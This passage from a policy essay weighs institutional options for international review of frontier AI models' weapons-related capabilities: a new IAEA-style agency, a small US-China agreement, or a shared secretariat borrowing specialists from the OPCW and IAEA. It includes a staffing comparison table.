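There have been several proposals for a new international AI organisation. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an authority like the IAEA for the most advanced systems, with powers to inspect them and require audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that year that he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed the certifying organisation described earlier. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. A Shanghai headquarters might make American participation harder, much as the network of institutes is a poor choice for China.

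A new agency could have exactly the powers a review needs and cover all four kinds of weapon. Its treaty could let findings stand without a vote and oblige members to fund the agency. But it would take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and the agency came into being in July 1957. Negotiators had finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention by the time it opened for signature in January 1993, but the OPCW didn't start work until 1997.

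Requiring many specific countries to ratify the agency's founding treaty could delay its start further. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several haven't, including the United States and China. An AI treaty would be of little use without those two countries, but if it also required many others, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

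A small agreement among states with leading developers could begin sooner. The United States and China might start, with Britain, the European Union and perhaps a few others joining them. Brazil and Argentina set a precedent for rivals starting small. Both had run secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Later that year they signed an agreement that also brought in the IAEA. But they were on better terms than the United States and China are, and inspectors counting uranium see fewer secrets than reviewers reading transcripts about pathogens. An AI version would probably need reviewers from countries that both sides trust, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

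If the body had only two members, either government could stop the work by leaving. The agreement could at least let the reviewers publish their findings without the members' approval, so that neither government could block publication while remaining a member. In a larger group, one departure would be less likely to end the reviews, but the other members couldn't replace the United States or China.

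Countries outside a small agreement between AI powers could fairly object that its members were judging themselves. These countries would face the same risk of attack but have no say in how the members tested their models. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has caused similar resentment for decades because it gives five countries a special status. To reduce the problem, the members could accept any state that met the agreement's terms, admit reviewers from non-members and publish the verdicts. The agreement would also need new members over time, because a company in a country outside it could release a dangerous open-weight model.

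### One body for every weapon, or a shared secretariat?

The states would also have to decide who employs the weapons scientists. A single body could cover all four kinds of weapon with its own staff. Alternatively, a small AI secretariat could borrow chemists through the OPCW, nuclear specialists through the IAEA and biologists from a list linked to the Biological Weapons Convention. The states could also run a separate AI panel under each existing system, but this would waste the people who are hardest to find.

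The seven-person team described earlier had three AI evaluators, two statisticians and two weapons scientists. The table shows how many reviewers each arrangement would use for one assessment that covers all four kinds of weapon and needs two specialists for each.

| Arrangement | AI evaluators | Statisticians | Weapons scientists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate panels | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
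| One body or a shared secretariat | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

Separate panels would need more than twice as many people because most of the work is the same for every weapon. For example, a reviewer who can tell that State A's testers made too few attempts at the biology questions can also judge the chemistry questions. Separate panels could also disagree, with one accepting State A's elicitation of a model and another rejecting State A's elicitation of the same model.

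A single body and a shared secretariat would need the same number of reviewers, so the choice between them depends mainly on secrecy and politics. A single body would have one set of rules and one director responsible for the verdict. But it would hold the most dangerous findings about every kind of weapon in one place and have to build its own protection against spies. Under a shared secretariat, the OPCW could keep the chemical evidence under rules that states already accept, and only cleared specialists would see the nuclear evidence. The secretariat would need little more than the filings, the counts and the reviewers' conclusions.

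Shared arrangements can be slow, however. If the IAEA took three months to release a specialist, it would delay the review of State A's model. Two organisations might also disagree about whether an example was safe to publish. The agreement should give the AI secretariat the final say over deadlines and the wording of its verdict, while each weapons organisation controls its own secrets. It should also let the secretariat recruit specialists directly when an organisation doesn't supply them in time.

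The secretariat would need that power from the start for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no experts to lend. It could ask the agreement's members and the science academies to nominate biologists, then use the convention's science mechanism if governments ever create it.

A small agreement with a shared secretariat, perhaps in offices rented from the OPCW, looks like the most practical way to start. It would need the fewest governments to agree and could use existing protection for some of the secrets. If the December session of the biological weapons talks collapsed, the secretariat would lose only one possible source of biologists, whereas a panel hosted by the Biological Weapons Convention would be left without a host.
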